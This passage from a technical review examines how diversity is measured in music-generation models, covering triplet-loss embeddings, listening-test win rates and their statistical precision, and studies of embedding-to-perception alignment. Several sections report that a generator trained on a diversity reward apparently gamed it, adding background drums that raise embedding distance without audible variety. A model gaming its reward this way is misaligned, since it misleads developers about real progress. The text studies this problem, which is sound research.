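Here a is any chunk, p is another chunk of the same song, n is a chunk of a different song, d is the distance between two vectors, and m is a fixed margin. If m is 0.2, p is 0.3 from a, and n is 0.4 from a, the loss is 0.1. The loss reaches zero once n is at least 0.2 further from a than p is. The team trained on "semi-hard" examples, in which n is further from a than p is, but by less than the margin.

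This training favors features that stay the same throughout a song but differ between songs, such as the instruments, the singer's voice and the production. Melody and chords change from one phrase to the next, and training pulls two chunks of a song together even when their tunes differ, so the model should learn to discount many differences in melody. Two generated clips with the same guitar sound but different tunes could end up almost as close as the verse and chorus of one song, and so earn little reward. Yet melody was one of the things the MusicRL team wanted to vary.

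The team also added noise to the training audio and shifted its tempo and pitch, which developers usually do to make a model ignore such changes. Ignoring pitch shifts makes sense, since a transposed copy is hardly a new piece, but a slow track and a fast one can be quite different responses to a prompt. The four-second window is also too short to capture the overall form of a piece.

The paper does not test which musical attributes the vectors preserve, so these are expectations rather than findings. Models tuned for maximum diversity sometimes added excessive background drums, a bias that Cideron and colleagues attribute to the embedding model. If drums change a clip's vector a lot, adding them to one clip of a pair is an easy way to increase the reward.

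### Comparing pairs of clips

For each prompt, raters heard two clips from one model and two from another, and rated how diverse each pair was. Each of the 50 prompts had three raters, giving 150 ratings for every comparison between two models. A separate quality test used one clip per model for each of about 100 prompts.

The merged model in the table is the equal average of the students with β = 0 and β = 15. The win rates count a tie as half a win, whereas MusicRL's exclude ties. The difference in distance comes from the automatic scores for eight clips per prompt.

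| Comparison | Difference in distance | Variety: wins–losses–ties | Variety: win rate | Quality: win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 15 over guided MusicRL-R | 0.28 | 100–30–20 | 73% | 41% |
| β = 15 over β = 0 | 0.28 | 108–22–20 | 79% | 45% |
| β = 15 over MusicRL-R | 0.14 | 57–56–37 | 50% | 58% |
| MusicRL-R over guided MusicRL-R | 0.14 | 107–23–20 | 78% | 32% |
| Merged model over guided MusicRL-R | 0.12 | 74–53–23 | 57% | 51% |
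| MusicRL-R over merged model | 0.02 | 95–28–27 | 72% | 28% |

Raters could hear that guidance reduces variety. They judged MusicRL-R more varied without guidance than with it in 78% of comparisons, counting ties as half. They heard almost no difference in variety between the guided model and the student with β at 0 (52% to 48%). This is consistent with the automatic measurements, which found that distillation reproduces the loss of variety but doesn't increase it.

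The diversity reward brought back variety that listeners could hear. The student with β at 15 matched MusicRL-R without guidance on variety and beat it on quality. Its music was more varied than the guided model's but lower in quality.

### How precise is the test?

With 150 independent judgments and no ties, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of √(0.25/150), or about 4 percentage points. The merged model's 57% win rate over the guided model then has a 95% interval of about 49% to 65%, which includes 50% and so is compatible with no difference.

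Ties narrow the interval because each counts as half a win, which is close to the average. With the 23 ties in this comparison, the margin is about 7.3 points and the interval is 49.7% to 64.3%.

The margin of error can be wider when several raters judge the same prompt. Three raters may agree because one model happened to produce an unusually varied pair for that prompt, even if its output isn't more varied in general. If the correlation between raters of the same prompt is ρ, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + 2ρ. At ρ = 0.3, the margin rises from 7.3 to about 9.2 points.

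Cideron and colleagues' own tests are more favorable to the merged model, with p-values of 0.023 from a paired t-test and 0.016 from a Wilcoxon signed-rank test. Both tests use the size of the difference between two ratings, while a win rate uses only its direction, so raters may have favored the merged model by larger margins than they favored the other model. If the tests treated all 150 ratings as independent, shared prompts would weaken these results too. Neither p-value is below 0.005, the threshold under the strict Bonferroni correction for the paper's ten pairwise model comparisons.

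The merged model also won 58% of comparisons against the student with β at 0, with p-values of 0.039 and 0.053. This adds some support, but if raters heard the same merged-model clips in both comparisons, it adds less than a separate experiment would. A small gain in variety is likely but not firmly established. If the true win rate is 57%, a new test would need about 330 independent judgments for an 80% chance of detecting it. Using new prompts would help more than having new raters judge the old ones.

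The larger differences are secure. Even if the three raters of each prompt always agreed, leaving effectively 50 judgments, the interval for the 73% result would stay above 60%.

### Why do the listeners and the automatic score disagree?

The distance between clips rose by 0.14 from the guided model to MusicRL-R, and by another 0.14 from MusicRL-R to the student with β at 15. Listeners clearly heard the first increase (78%) but not the second (50%). Sampling error cannot explain the difference between these results, because the interval for the second runs from about 43% to 57%.

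Cideron and colleagues attribute the tie to reward hacking. By their account, training increased the distance through changes, such as extra drums, that listeners do not hear as more variety.

The test might also be insensitive to differences between pairs that are both very varied. Once two clips sound like different pieces, a rater may have no way to call another pair more diverse. The 37 ties in this comparison, the most of any in the test, are consistent with that explanation, but raters would also tie often if the two models were equally diverse.

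The merged model's automatic distance score was only 0.02 below that of MusicRL-R, but listeners found MusicRL-R more varied 95 times and the merged model more varied only 28 times. A ceiling cannot explain this result, because both models scored below the student with β at 15, so listeners had room to rate either one higher. Reward hacking fits better, because half of the merged model's weights come from a student trained on the diversity reward.

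Acoustic artifacts could also explain both results. MusicRL-R without guidance produces more of them, and two clips with different flaws may sound more diverse to a rater. The embedding model was trained on noisy audio, so it should be less sensitive to at least some of those flaws. If so, the raters gave MusicRL-R credit for varied defects, and the student with β at 15 could have more musical variety than MusicRL-R despite the tie. Cideron and colleagues noticed a wider range of rhythms from this student than from the guided model on the prompt "Rock song."

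The published ratings are not enough to distinguish between the two explanations, because raters gave one overall judgment of diversity. Separate ratings for melody, rhythm and sound quality would help. If they showed that MusicRL-R's pairs differed mainly in sound quality and the student's pairs mainly in rhythm, the automatic score would look more accurate than the tie suggests.

### Do embedding distances match what people hear?

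Embedding distances can help find music that people hear as similar. Barnett, Flores Garcia and Pardo (2024), in *Exploring Musical Roots*, tested two embedding models, CLAP and CLMR (a model trained only on musical audio), on three-second clips from a collection of 5 million. They report that a listening test with crowd workers supported both models' similarity measures. Measuring diversity is harder than finding similar clips in a large collection, because it requires ranking differences among clips generated from the same prompt.

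Vohra and Akama (2026), in *Interpretable and Perceptually-Aligned Music Similarity with Pretrained Embeddings*, used ABX tests, in which a listener decides which of two clips is closer to a third. They found that CLAP and MuQ-MuLan, another model for music and text, matched listeners without further training about as well as models built specifically to measure similarity. They improved the match by separating recordings into instruments and weighting each instrument's contribution.

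The agreement depends on the musical attribute. Batlle-Roca, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Human and Computer Alignment of Attribute-Based Music Matches*, asked 83 musically experienced listeners to compare ten-second excerpts. For each of 300 cases, at least three listeners heard a reference and two other excerpts, A and B. They chose A, B or neither as the better match in melody, harmony, rhythm, voice and timbre. The team turned the answers into a preference score,

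s = (votes for B − votes for A) / all votes

and compared it with four automatic measures by Kendall's τ. This correlation is 1 when two rankings agree completely, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they are opposite.

On human-made music, the embedding models CLAP and Discogs-EffNet correlated strongly with listeners' judgments of rhythm, timbre and voice. A measure designed to find cover versions best matched their judgments of melody and harmony. No measure matched the listeners on all five attributes. CLAP distances are thus a better guide to variety in sound and rhythm than in melody, which limits what DRAGON's Vendi scores can show about melodic variety.

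On 120 cases with clips from Stable Audio Open, a text-to-audio diffusion model, all correlations were between −0.11 and 0.21, and most were not significant. The listeners hardly agreed with each other on these clips and chose "neither" 52–64% of the time, so there was no stable ranking for a measure to match. Batlle-Roca and colleagues blame artifacts from how they generated the clips. These results therefore don't show that embedding distances fail on all generated music. In 30 cases of AI-generated music from press reports about copying, the pattern was similar to that for human-made music, though less certain.

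The human-made cases were mostly covers and suspected plagiarism, chosen for their strong resemblance. Two clips generated for the prompt "upbeat workout music" usually share much less, so the correlations could be lower for such clips.

*ARIA* (2026) suggests why CLAP is weaker on harmony. It compared the main direction along which each embedding model ranks music with computed features of the music. MERT, which was trained on audio without text descriptions, scored 0.68 for alignment with harmony and 0.90 for timbre, where 1 is complete alignment. CLAP did not align strongly with any single attribute, which the paper attributes to training on text that describes sound sources in broad terms. The study used computed features, so it does not show that MERT distances match human judgments better than CLAP distances do.

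How well an embedding matches listeners' judgments also depends on how it is extracted from the network. *Assessing the Alignment of Audio Representations with Timbre Similarity Ratings* (2025) compared many representations with human ratings from 21 datasets. "Style" embeddings derived from CLAP matched the ratings better than CLAP's ordinary embeddings. A low diversity score from one kind of CLAP embedding therefore doesn't necessarily mean that listeners would hear little variety in timbre.

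Cideron and colleagues suggest training an embedding model directly on people's judgments of similarity, or using several diversity rewards for different attributes, such as voice, key and tempo. *MERIT* (2026) adds small networks to MERT to measure similarity in melody, rhythm and timbre separately, which is close to what the second idea needs. A diversity reward based on the melody measure would target a kind of variety that the reward in the distillation study probably undervalued, though a generator could still learn to exploit the new reward.

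### Other ways to rate variety by ear

Pairs of clips are simple for raters to judge, but a rater who hears only two clips can easily miss a model's repetition. Suppose a model has 20 stock clips for a prompt and picks among them at random. Two clips will be the same only 5% of the time, while a set of ten will contain at least one repeat about 93% of the time.

*SAGE-Music* (Tan, Luo and colleagues, 2025) used larger sets of pieces to compare four models that write notes. Six annotators rated each model once, from 1 to 5, after listening to 8–10 of its pieces. A 1 means that the pieces barely differ in genre, melody, harmony, rhythm or instruments, a 3 means some variety but one dominant style, and a 5 means that every piece is stylistically unique. The team's own model, also called SAGE-Music, scored significantly higher than two of the others and slightly but not significantly higher than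 the third.

This method would need changes before researchers could use it to study tuning. The models generated music without a prompt, so the ratings cover each model's whole range and cannot show a loss of variety among outputs for the same prompt. The scale also relies heavily on genre, so a model that follows a prompt for jazz could hardly earn a 5, however much its melodies and arrangements vary. The top rating also requires creative and engaging music, so it measures quality as well as variety.

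Six ratings per model give an imprecise mean. If the ratings have a standard deviation of 0.8, the 95% margin of error for the mean is about 0.8 points on a five-point scale. Adding pieces to each rating does not solve this, and it makes the task more tiring. Jónsson and colleagues point out that repeatedly judging many different sounds can cause mental fatigue.

Ratings of separate attributes can show what kind of variety changed. In the *MERIT* listening test, 15 music experts rated how similar pairs of clips were in melody, rhythm and timbre, each from 0 to 100. Pairs designed to share a melody averaged 60.0 for melody but also 53.4 for rhythm, so raters could not fully separate the two. Batlle-Roca and colleagues found that listeners agreed most about melody, with 81.6% choosing the same answer on average, and least about harmony, with 75.0%. Harmony may therefore need more raters than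 melody for the same precision.

Spontaneous comments, like the complaint about repeated chords in the live accompaniment study, can reveal repetition but do not measure it.

A listener could also sort eight clips generated from one prompt into groups that sound like versions of the same idea. The entropy formula used for styles would convert the group sizes into an effective number of ideas, which is about 2.8 for groups of four, two and two clips. Researchers could compare this number with the Vendi score for the same clips. If listeners made no more groups from the clips of the student with β at 15 than from MusicRL-R's, that would support the reward-hacking explanation, especially if the listeners ignored differences in sound quality.
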